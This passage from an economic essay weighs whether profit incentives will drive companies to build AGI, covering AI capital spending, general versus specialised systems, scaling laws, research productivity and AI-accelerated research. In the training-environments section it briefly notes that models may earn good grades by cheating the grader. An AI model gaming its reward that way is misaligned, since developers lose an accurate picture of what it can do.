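Much of what customers pay for AI therefore passes through the builders to the owners of data centres. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, sell computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it. Ehsan points out that some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. Adding up the revenue of every company involved also counts the same dollar more than once, first when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays Amazon.

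The largest technology companies are spending on a similar scale. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Together that is around $500 billion, most of it for data centres.

If $500 billion of equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, the equipment has to bring in about $130 billion a year after running costs. If the companies spend the same amount every year, they will soon have five years' worth of equipment in use, which has to bring in about $660 billion a year. Four of the nine revenues in the table are smaller than this. Some of the equipment will pay for itself through advertising and ordinary cloud services, but spending at this rate would be hard to justify without a large new source of income.

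### What investors' behaviour shows

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest such sale in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97. At that price, the company was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). Some figures were higher, including one above $2 trillion during the day, partly because some people also count shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

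This happened during a steep fall in technology shares. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, had dropped 5.5% on November 5 (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) described investors as worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares rose 17% (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

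A fall in a chip maker's shares is poor evidence about how much work machines will do. The shares can fall because the company's customers are having trouble borrowing, or because investors expect competition to push prices down. In the second case, AI might be spreading faster than expected, with the savings going to buyers.

We also can't tell from Anthropic's high valuation alone whether investors are pricing in a chance of AGI. Ehsan gives share prices of 13 times yearly earnings for Alphabet and 38 times for Amazon. If investors value Anthropic at 20 times its eventual yearly profit, a price of $1.3 trillion implies a profit of $65 billion a year. It could earn that by selling very good tools to programmers and office workers, without building AGI. But the price would also make sense to an investor who saw a 10% chance of $650 billion a year from automating much of the economy and a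 90% chance of nothing.

Uncertainty about next year's revenue alone is enough to change whether the shares are a good purchase. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the ten-year return for someone who bought shares at a price that valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. It assumed that revenue after the first year would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than from lending to the US government. If it is $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4–13.9% a year. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that Anthropic's history was too short to tell which was more likely.

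Investors' behaviour does show that many people with money at stake think the reward is large enough to fund the attempt. That matters to the argument that incentives will lead companies to build AGI, even if those people are wrong about the reward. The investors who lost fortunes in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s still paid for a great deal of track. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, according to Mowshowitz, and the sale brought in another $81.3 billion. Together these would cover a little over two years of its commitments even if it had no revenue.

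## Testing whether the reward favours one general system over many specialised ones

Investors who want a share of the world's wages could fund thousands of separate programs instead of AGI, such as one that reads X-rays, another that drafts contracts and another that plans delivery routes. Together these might do as much paid work as a single system that could learn all of it. The prospect of earning those wages is therefore an incentive to build AGI only if investors have a reason to prefer the general system. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave two such reasons in their survey of the risks of AGI, published online in December 2014, years before anyone could buy access to a general-purpose language model.

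### Two claims about narrow machines

Sotala and Yampolskiy first claim that an AGI would make replacing people "much cheaper and more profitable" to the extent that it could learn new tasks without much re-engineering. Companies were already replacing workers with narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one kind of task. The examples they mention are programs that find relevant documents for lawyers and virtual assistants that answer customers. But moving a narrow system to a new task often took major changes or a complete redesign. An AGI that still needed a great deal of re-engineering for each task would save little.

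Sotala and Yampolskiy's second claim is that once narrow systems have taken over the tasks that suit them, further automation depends on tasks that require adaptability and flexibility, which narrow systems lack. They expect these tasks to make up a growing part of the economy, so the incentive to build AGI gets stronger as automation proceeds.

They don't explain why that part would grow, but it follows if the elasticity of substitution is below one. In the contract economy, negotiators originally receive $3 million of the firms' $10 million in costs, or 30%. If the price of drafting falls from $4 million to $2 million and the firms sell as many contracts as before, the negotiators' share rises to 37.5%. If drafting falls to $400,000, their share rises to 47%.

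The negotiators still earn $3 million, though, and this is the market for a negotiating machine. It grows only if cheaper contracts sell in greater numbers or negotiators' pay rises. If sales rose to 15,000 contracts, for example, the negotiators' wage bill would be $4.5 million. Sales and pay often rise in a growing economy, so the second claim is plausible, but it depends on demand as well as on what machines can't yet do. Some of the remaining work may also have little to do with adaptability, since a hairdresser's customers, for example, may just prefer a person.

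### Nilsson's case for teachable systems

Nilsson had been urging other AI researchers to work on general systems since the 1990s. Nilsson (1995) recounted in *Eye on the Prize* that the field had set out to write programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, but had moved to "performance programs" that were highly skilled in one area. He thought it was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. He called such systems "habile".

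In the 2005 article that introduced the employment test, Nilsson argued against building special-purpose systems to automate paid work, since people do thousands of different jobs. He wanted researchers to start with a system that had minimal, although still extensive, built-in abilities, and then teach it each job.

Customers were less keen on general-purpose robots. In a history of the field, Nilsson (2010) recalls proposing them in the 1970s and 1980s, only for potential sponsors to ask, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" Sponsors with a specific problem were seldom satisfied to hear that it was general purpose. Their objection was reasonable, because a factory that needs a welder has no use for a machine that can also do household chores. Generality saves money only across many tasks, and no single sponsor had enough of them.

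Specialised designs could also be very good. In 2005 a Stanford car called Stanley recorded the fastest time in a driverless race across the desert. Its vision software took a nearby patch of ground that the car's lasers had found to be safe and looked for ground that looked the same up to 70 metres ahead, without identifying the objects in front of it.

The computer, Turing's universal machine, is an early example of a general machine beating specialised ones. Programming it for each job, which Turing called "office work" in a passage Nilsson quotes, turned out to be so much work that millions of people now earn a living from it. So a machine can be general in principle and still need a lot of expensive work before it can do any particular job.

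### The break-even rule

The choice between general and specialised systems can be reduced to three costs. Let *G* be the cost of building a general system, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *c* the cost of building a specialised system for one task. For *n* tasks,

cost of the general system = G + a × n

cost of the specialised systems = c × n

The two are equal at

n = G ÷ (c − a)

and the general system is cheaper for any larger number of tasks. As an illustration, suppose that the general system costs $10 billion to build and $2 million to adapt to each task, while a specialised system costs $20 million. Each task then saves $18 million, and the general system pays for itself after about 556 tasks. Nilsson's list had more than 1,500 jobs. Even with only one task from each, 1,500 specialised systems would cost $30 billion, against $13 billion for the general one.

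The table gives the break-even number for other invented costs, with specialised systems still at $20 million each.

| Cost of building the general system | Adapting it costs $2 million a task | $10 million | $18 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 56 | 100 | 500 |
| $10 billion | 556 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| $100 billion | 5,556 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

If adapting a general system to each task costs as much as building a specialised one, the general system never pays for itself. The cost of adaptation therefore deserves at least as much attention as the more newsworthy cost of building the largest models.

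The rule treats success as certain. If a builder has only a one in four chance of getting a working general system for its $10 billion, and otherwise has to go back to specialised ones, the break-even number of tasks rises to about 2,200. The rule also leaves out running costs. A large general model usually needs more compute than a small specialised one for the same task. If that costs an extra $1 million a year per task for ten years, the saving per task falls from $18 million to $8 million, and the break-even number is 1,250 even if success is certain.

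The rule also assumes that someone will automate all *n* tasks either way, but many tasks are worth too little to justify a system of their own, which favours generality. Suppose that 300 tasks are worth $60 million each and another 2,000 are worth $10 million each, and that the builders collect all of this value. Makers of specialised systems would automate only the 300 and make a profit of $12 billion. A general system would cost more than theirs for those 300 tasks alone, but it can take on each new task for $2 million, so its builder would automate all 2,300 and make a profit of $23.4 billion. Tasks worth too little to automate separately can therefore make a general system the more profitable choice.

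The rule doesn't specify how general the system has to be. A system that can learn 1,000 kinds of office work would easily pass the threshold in the first illustration, yet be unable to do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide all AI into narrow systems and AGI, but say they do so only for simplicity. A builder can stop anywhere between the two, and will have a reason to if the last tasks are unusually hard to teach.

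### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the economic reasons for building AGI were surprisingly weak. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, he wrote, and no single service needs every ability. Customers as a whole do need a steady supply of new services, but that requires a general ability to *develop* AI systems, which companies can build up gradually by automating their own research. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services.

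He also suggested how thousands of services could look like one system to the user. Neural networks represent images, sentences or products as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. Software could represent tasks and services in the same way and send each request to the service with the closest match. The retailer Alibaba was already using this method to recommend products from among billions. Drexler compares services to tiles, each covering part of the space of possible tasks. When a request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a new system to fill it.

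Critics had told Drexler that developing so many separate systems would cost too much, which is also Sotala and Yampolskiy's first claim. He answered that developers rarely start from nothing. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines vision, planning and speech components, and developers can reuse each of these elsewhere. He therefore expected *c*, the cost of a specialised system in the break-even rule, to fall. If it fell from $20 million to $5 million, the general system would need about 3,300 tasks to break even, and at $2 million it never would. But automated research should also make general systems cheaper to build and adapt, so it is hard to say which approach it would help more.

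Drexler's services have other commercial advantages. Engineers can test each component separately, and customers can choose between competing suppliers or have one system check another's work. A hospital might well pay more for a diagnostic program that does only one task and has passed a trial in that form.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Drexler uses "AGI" to mean a single agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world, rather than any machine that can do all kinds of work. He writes that a broad, well-integrated set of services would itself be general artificial intelligence, and by the broader definition it would come close to being AGI. Whether it counts as one system is the same question that arose when OpenAI's contract with Microsoft changed the charter's "systems" to "system". Drexler rejected the economic reason for predicting AGI agents,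 but he still thought people would probably build them unless somebody prevented it, because so many want to "realize the dream".

### Tools and agents

A related dispute is over whether AI will act or only advise. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that systems which act for themselves would outcompete such tools.

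Part of Gwern's argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest part of a process limits how much one can gain by speeding up the rest. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes over each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The same limit applies in the contract economy, where a person took two days to draft a contract and takes half a day to check a routine machine draft. Even a machine that drafts instantly lets each worker handle only four times as many routine contracts. Unusual contracts take a day and a half to check, so the gain is only a third. The owner therefore stands to gain more from removing the person as the machine improves.

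Gwern illustrates this with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other part of the argument is that a system that can act often learns more from the same amount of data and compute, because it can choose which data to study, run an experiment or look something up. Gwern adds that an agent can always decide to do nothing except give advice, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. This is convincing about ability but less so about what people will buy, since a bank may accept a slower system to avoid a rare disaster. Gwern agrees that regulation and fear of such disasters could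 delay the switch to agents.

AI companies now train their models to act on their own because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI.

But an agent doesn't have to be general. A trading program acts by itself and does only one thing, and the services Drexler describes include agents with limited jobs. An economy full of narrow agents would be consistent with everything Gwern says about competition.

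The argument is a bigger problem for Drexler when a job needs several services in a row. If people carry the work from one service to the next, they slow the job down. If software does it, it has to interpret almost any request, pick the right services and detect when one of them has produced nonsense. Drexler accepts that his scheme needs a coordinating service like this, which would closely resemble Nilsson's habile system, a general program that uses specialised ones as tools.

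### General models against specialised ones

When Drexler was writing, developers usually trained a separate network for each task, such as recognising faces or sorting photographs. He thought it would be surprising if a single design were the best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

In 2018 Google researchers released BERT, a language model they had pretrained, meaning they trained it to fill in missing words in a huge collection of text before giving it any particular task. With one extra layer and about an hour of further training per task, BERT beat the best previous systems on eleven language tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could often give a usable answer without further training if a user described the task and gave a few examples, though on many tests it still did worse than models trained for the purpose.

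Then general models began to beat specialised models in their own fields. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model trained on a large archive of financial documents as well as ordinary text. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared it with OpenAI's general model GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of questions about companies' financial reports, and BloombergGPT 43%. Smaller models trained for a single task were still better at picking out the names of people and companies.

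Translation is a useful test case because Drexler used it as his main example of a separate service. In the 2024 round of an annual contest for translation systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, was among the winners for most language pairs. Drexler had expected a good translator to need broad knowledge of the world, including history, psychology and engineering. A company that has paid to give a model all that knowledge has little reason to sell it only as a translator.

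These examples support Sotala and Yampolskiy's first claim. Pretraining made *G* much larger, but for many tasks it cut *a* from months of engineering to an afternoon of writing instructions. Builders also got around the sponsors' objection to Nilsson's robots by selling each model to millions of customers with different problems. They paid for the next model with that income and money from enthusiastic investors, so nobody had to fund all of *G* in advance.

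The evidence for the second claim is weaker. General models spread before narrow systems had taken over all the easy tasks. They were first adopted for ordinary work such as summarising documents and answering customers, some of which narrow programs were already doing, because one model could do all of it cheaply.

### What still has to be built for each task

Some specialised systems remain useful alongside general models. Google DeepMind designed AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. A general model doesn't replace AlphaFold, but it can help a biologist decide which protein to study and then run a program like AlphaFold. Nilsson described this arrangement in 1995.

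General models also need surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, to give them access to files, let them run programs and show them the results. *SWE-agent* (John Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using a set of real software faults. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of them when it received the relevant files and had to answer in one go. With an interface that let it search, edit and test the code, it fixed 12.5%. Models have improved greatly since then, but a law firm still has to connect one to its own documents and decide what the model may do with them.

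Some tasks need new training data as well. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help teach its AI to build financial models in spreadsheets. If 100 of them worked 200 hours each, which is a guess, they would earn $3 million in total, close to the $2 million adaptation cost in the illustration.

Mechanize, a startup that hopes to automate all work, sells training environments to AI developers. An environment simulates part of a job, such as fixing a fault in a copy of a company's software, and includes a program that grades the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a good grade. Somebody has to design the simulation and make sure the model can't get a good grade by cheating. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had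 discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2 million a task, $1 billion would pay for 500 tasks.

Developers use the environments to improve one model, which they then sell to everyone, so this spending belongs under *a*, not *c*, and doesn't prove that the models aren't general. It does matter whether the spending falls. Mechanize's founders argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that training on thousands of varied environments would produce models that pick up unfamiliar tasks quickly, as GPT-3 did after training on a great deal of varied text. They guessed that this would require tasks that would take people about 10,000 years in total. If they are right, later tasks will need few environments of their own. If skills transfer poorly, developers will have to keep buying environments for every new kind of work, and the product will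 be closer to a large collection of specialised systems.

The models are also partly specialised inside. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It selects groups of parameters by a matching process similar to the one Drexler proposed for services. But nobody can buy these groups separately, and they don't correspond to jobs such as drafting or accounting.

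For work at a computer, the reward has so far favoured general models with specialised additions. Drexler was right that useful products would combine many components, but he did not foresee that a great many of these products would rely on the same few models. This is good evidence that companies will keep paying for broader systems, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for one that can do everything, since most of the savings come well before a system is that general.

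Physical work could favour specialised machines instead. Pretraining was affordable partly because the internet already held text about almost every office job, and there is no comparable record of how to fit a pipe or lift a patient. Robots can transfer some skills. Nilsson describes a Stanford robot, STAIR, that learned to grasp from pictures of a few common objects, such as staplers and mugs, and then picked up unfamiliar ones 87.8% of the time. But grasping is only a small part of a roofer's or a nurse's job. If builders have to collect most of the other data themselves, a general robot will cost far more to build and adapt, and a machine that only welds may remain the better purchase for a long time.

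## Checking for diminishing returns in building more capable systems

Companies will keep paying for broader systems only while the next one seems worth its cost. People who doubt the next system will be worth it often cite diminishing returns. They may mean that extra compute improves a model less and less, that each improvement takes more research than the last, or that customers have little use for a model smarter than the one they already have. Any of these can be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

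### What more compute buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text and measured each model's prediction error, or loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the right token, and a loss of 1.5 corresponds to 22%.

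With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss followed a power law:

loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss curve to flatten before reaching zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers now often add a floor to the formula, so only the loss above the floor shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the result as a local description of experiments rather than a universal law, because different experiments give different slopes. But the general pattern has lasted, and *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again finds an approximate power law for ordinary language models.

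Diminishing returns to compute are therefore well established when measured by loss, but loss is a poor guide to what a model is worth. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that they cover only pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

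Models with similar losses can differ greatly in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, compares several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Kaplan also observes that customers don't pay for loss, so a developer could let loss get worse at almost no commercial cost.

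### The capability index

Anthropic's measure is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and then choose the numbers that best fit

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

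A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The method can compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. It assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which is only roughly true. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than the formula predicted and worse on one that involved images.

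According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, and at the current rate the best score rises by that 24-point difference about every 20 months. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162, almost exactly on the trend line.

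Progress on the index has therefore sped up, but this alone doesn't measure the returns to compute, because developers were also spending more and finding better methods. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods with different amounts of compute. Capability rose by about 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. On this scale, which the original paper uses, the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

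Combining these estimates with the 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of what ten times the compute buys if methods stay the same.

| Measure | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Loss | 11% lower |
| Capability | 0.39 units higher, or about eight months of progress at the 2025 rate |
| Length of task | About four times as long |

Spending ten times as much on compute looks like a bad investment when measured by loss, but a much better one when measured by the length of tasks a model can complete. Returns still diminish by the second measure, since ten times the compute makes the tasks only four times as long. That multiple is uncertain, ranging from about three to five and a half depending on which LLaMA family one uses.

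Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. Going from 160 to 170 on the index may be a much bigger improvement than going from 130 to 140, or a much smaller one. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't mean each year's progress is worth the same amount of money.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

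Developers can also improve a model by finding better methods, but that takes research, and research may have diminishing returns of its own. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers gives an estimate of the number of researchers. Dividing the growth rate by that number gives research productivity. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, the average researcher must be contributing less to it.

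Computer chips are a well-known example of diminishing returns to research. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year as a result, which means it halved roughly every ten years. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) summarises similar results for crops and medicine.

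One objection is that the equation assumes exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the 1970s. Doubling the density again therefore meant adding another 32 million times the original density, so it isn't surprising that this took more researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher was achieving far more than before.

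By any count, chip makers kept hiring more researchers for over forty years because denser chips kept selling. Research productivity fell, which made progress more expensive but didn't stop it.

### How fast AI methods improve

Researchers usually measure improvements in AI methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took $100 million of compute to train would take about $17 million a year later and $3 million the year after. But their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because the three LLaMA families give such different values for the effect of compute.

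Whether AI research has diminishing returns also depends on how quickly the research effort is growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way of estimating this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

An r of 2 means efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of inputs. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, can therefore fall for decades while extra research still produces a great deal of progress.

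Suppose AI developers triple their research inputs every year. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, r is 1.6 (ln 6 ÷ ln 3), but if it only doubles, r is 0.6. Both rates of efficiency growth are within Ho and colleagues' range. The difference matters most if AI eventually does all the research, because better software would then increase the research effort. In the simplest models, progress then speeds up without extra compute if r is above one and slows down if it is below one.

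Companies may overestimate r because some methods help more at larger scales. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model in 2025 and another in 2026 with three times the compute. To match the 2026 model, the old methods would have needed about three times as much compute as the new ones. At the 2025 scale, they would have needed only 2.5 times as much. Davidson thinks the error is probably small. The error also matters less to an investor whose company plans to keep buying compute, since the company will get the larger benefit.

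Kaplan's essay suggests that better methods have recently mattered more than larger training runs, and 机器之心 reports his view that these methods account for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the best available at the time. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. Cheaper training runs don't necessarily lower the total cost of research, as Anthropic's enormous computing commitments show.

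### AI that helps with AI research

If AI can do part of the research, developers may be able to offset falling research productivity without hiring many more people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research may have sped up by less than that, because writing code is only one part of it and some of the extra code may not be very useful.

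METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

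*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, the result surprised people who had expected much less. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

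METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic also uses compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who work faster need more of this too. One model he uses, which comes from Greenblatt, is

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, doubling the pace of progress with the same research compute takes 3.5 times as much labour, whether from people or from AI. If research compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after counting the extra compute. If that is right, AI can make research much faster, but spending on compute will rise too.

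### When a better system is worth more

Even if compute and research keep producing more capable models, customers may have little reason to pay for them. More intelligence would not improve a payroll program that already gets every payslip right, and in many jobs the remaining problems, such as a client who takes a week to reply, have little to do with ability.

In the contract economy, a machine draft costs $200, and checking the draft of a routine contract costs another $100. A perfect machine at the same price would need no checking, so it would save the firms $100 on each of 5,000 routine contracts. People still draft the other 5,000 contracts, which are unusual, for $400 each, so the perfect machine would save $200 on each of those. Better drafting could therefore save the firms at most $1.5 million a year. Once drafts are perfect, a more intelligent machine would save nothing more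 on drafting. A machine that could also negotiate would be worth more, but only because it did another task.

Customers who gain little from a more capable system will care mostly about price. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two performed similarly on a general index, although Astra made significant gains in coding. Those gains might justify the price for a software company, but a company that uses AI to sort its email has little reason to pay for Astra.

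On the other hand, a small gain in reliability can turn an unusable system into a usable one. Suppose a job has 50 steps and fails if the machine gets any of them wrong. A person charges $400 for the job. Each attempt by the machine costs $20, but fixing a failure costs $1,000. The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that the machine never corrects itself.

| Steps done correctly | Jobs completed correctly | Average cost per job |
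|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | $656 |
| 99% | 61% | $415 |
| 99.5% | 78% | $242 |
| 99.9% | 95% | $69 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | $25 |

If the machine gets 99% of steps right, the employer should keep paying a person, but at 99.5% the machine saves $158 a job, even though a test of single steps would hardly show the difference. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents nine tenths of the remaining mistakes but saves only another $44. More intelligence is therefore worth a lot around the point where a machine becomes cheaper than a person, and little well before or after it.

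Recent models have improved in ways that could take some jobs past this point. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found Astra only modestly more accurate on factual questions. But the hallucination rate, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, fell from 92% to 51%. This helps a firm that has to check the answers, because it can pass the unanswered questions to a person. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer, up from 65.7% for Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

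Better models eventually stop adding value on any one task, such as drafting, but they can also automate tasks that nobody could automate before. Builders keep gaining as long as enough valuable tasks across the economy are just beyond what current models can do reliably.

### The investor's rule

Investors should pay for the next step as long as the revenue they expect it to add, after running costs, exceeds what it costs to build, even if it returns less per dollar than the step before. In the following illustration, each step costs ten times as much as the one before but adds three times as much revenue.

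| Step | Cost | Added revenue | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $20 billion | +$19 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $60 billion | +$50 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $180 billion | +$80 billion |
| 4 | $1,000 billion | $540 billion | −$460 billion |

Revenue per dollar falls at every step, from $20 to $6 to $1.80, but the third step is the most profitable. Someone who stopped at the first sign of diminishing returns would miss most of the profit. The fourth step adds more revenue than the other three together but loses money, so a sensible investor would stop after the third, even though demand for the product is still growing.

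The risk of failure can give a company reason to stop at an earlier step. If the third step has only an even chance of working, its expected revenue is $90 billion, less than the $100 billion it costs. But a company that doesn't take the step may also lose customers to a rival. Suppose it will lose $30 billion of its existing sales unless the step succeeds. Success is then worth $210 billion to the company, and an even chance of it is worth $105 billion, so the company should go ahead. Competition can therefore push companies to take steps that they would reject if they had no rivals.

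Better methods can make the fourth step worth its cost. If the compute for a given capability gets six times cheaper in a year, and compute is the only cost, a company that waits a year pays $167 billion for a step that adds $540 billion. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, methods don't improve at all, so waiting doesn't help. The company would also have to pay for the research that produces the better methods, and its rivals might find them too.

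If every step in the table added ten times as much revenue, investors would still pay for only five steps instead of three. When costs grow this much faster than revenue, even a reward the size of the world's wage bill pays for only a few more steps. Whether those are enough to reach AGI depends on how much each step improves the system's capabilities.

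## Checking whether demand settles what gets built

The investor's rule shows when the next step towards AGI is worth paying for, but we need a further argument to conclude that somebody will take it, because people don't take every profitable step. A government can tax or ban a profitable technology, engineers may prefer to build something else, and a company may hold back because its staff or the public think the product is too dangerous.

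### The view that technology has only one course

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They say people can put barriers in its way, but "these actions will only delay the inevitable". They argue that whatever anyone chooses now, humanity will end up with much the same inventions, "in roughly the same order". This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt.

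Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and cities laid out in grids before they had any contact. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's chip sales that nobody had enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 until around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

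Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult found the same process. But simultaneous discovery is much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone who could build something hesitates for the same reason, since nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. A list of inventions also leaves out whatever people could have invented profitably but didn't.

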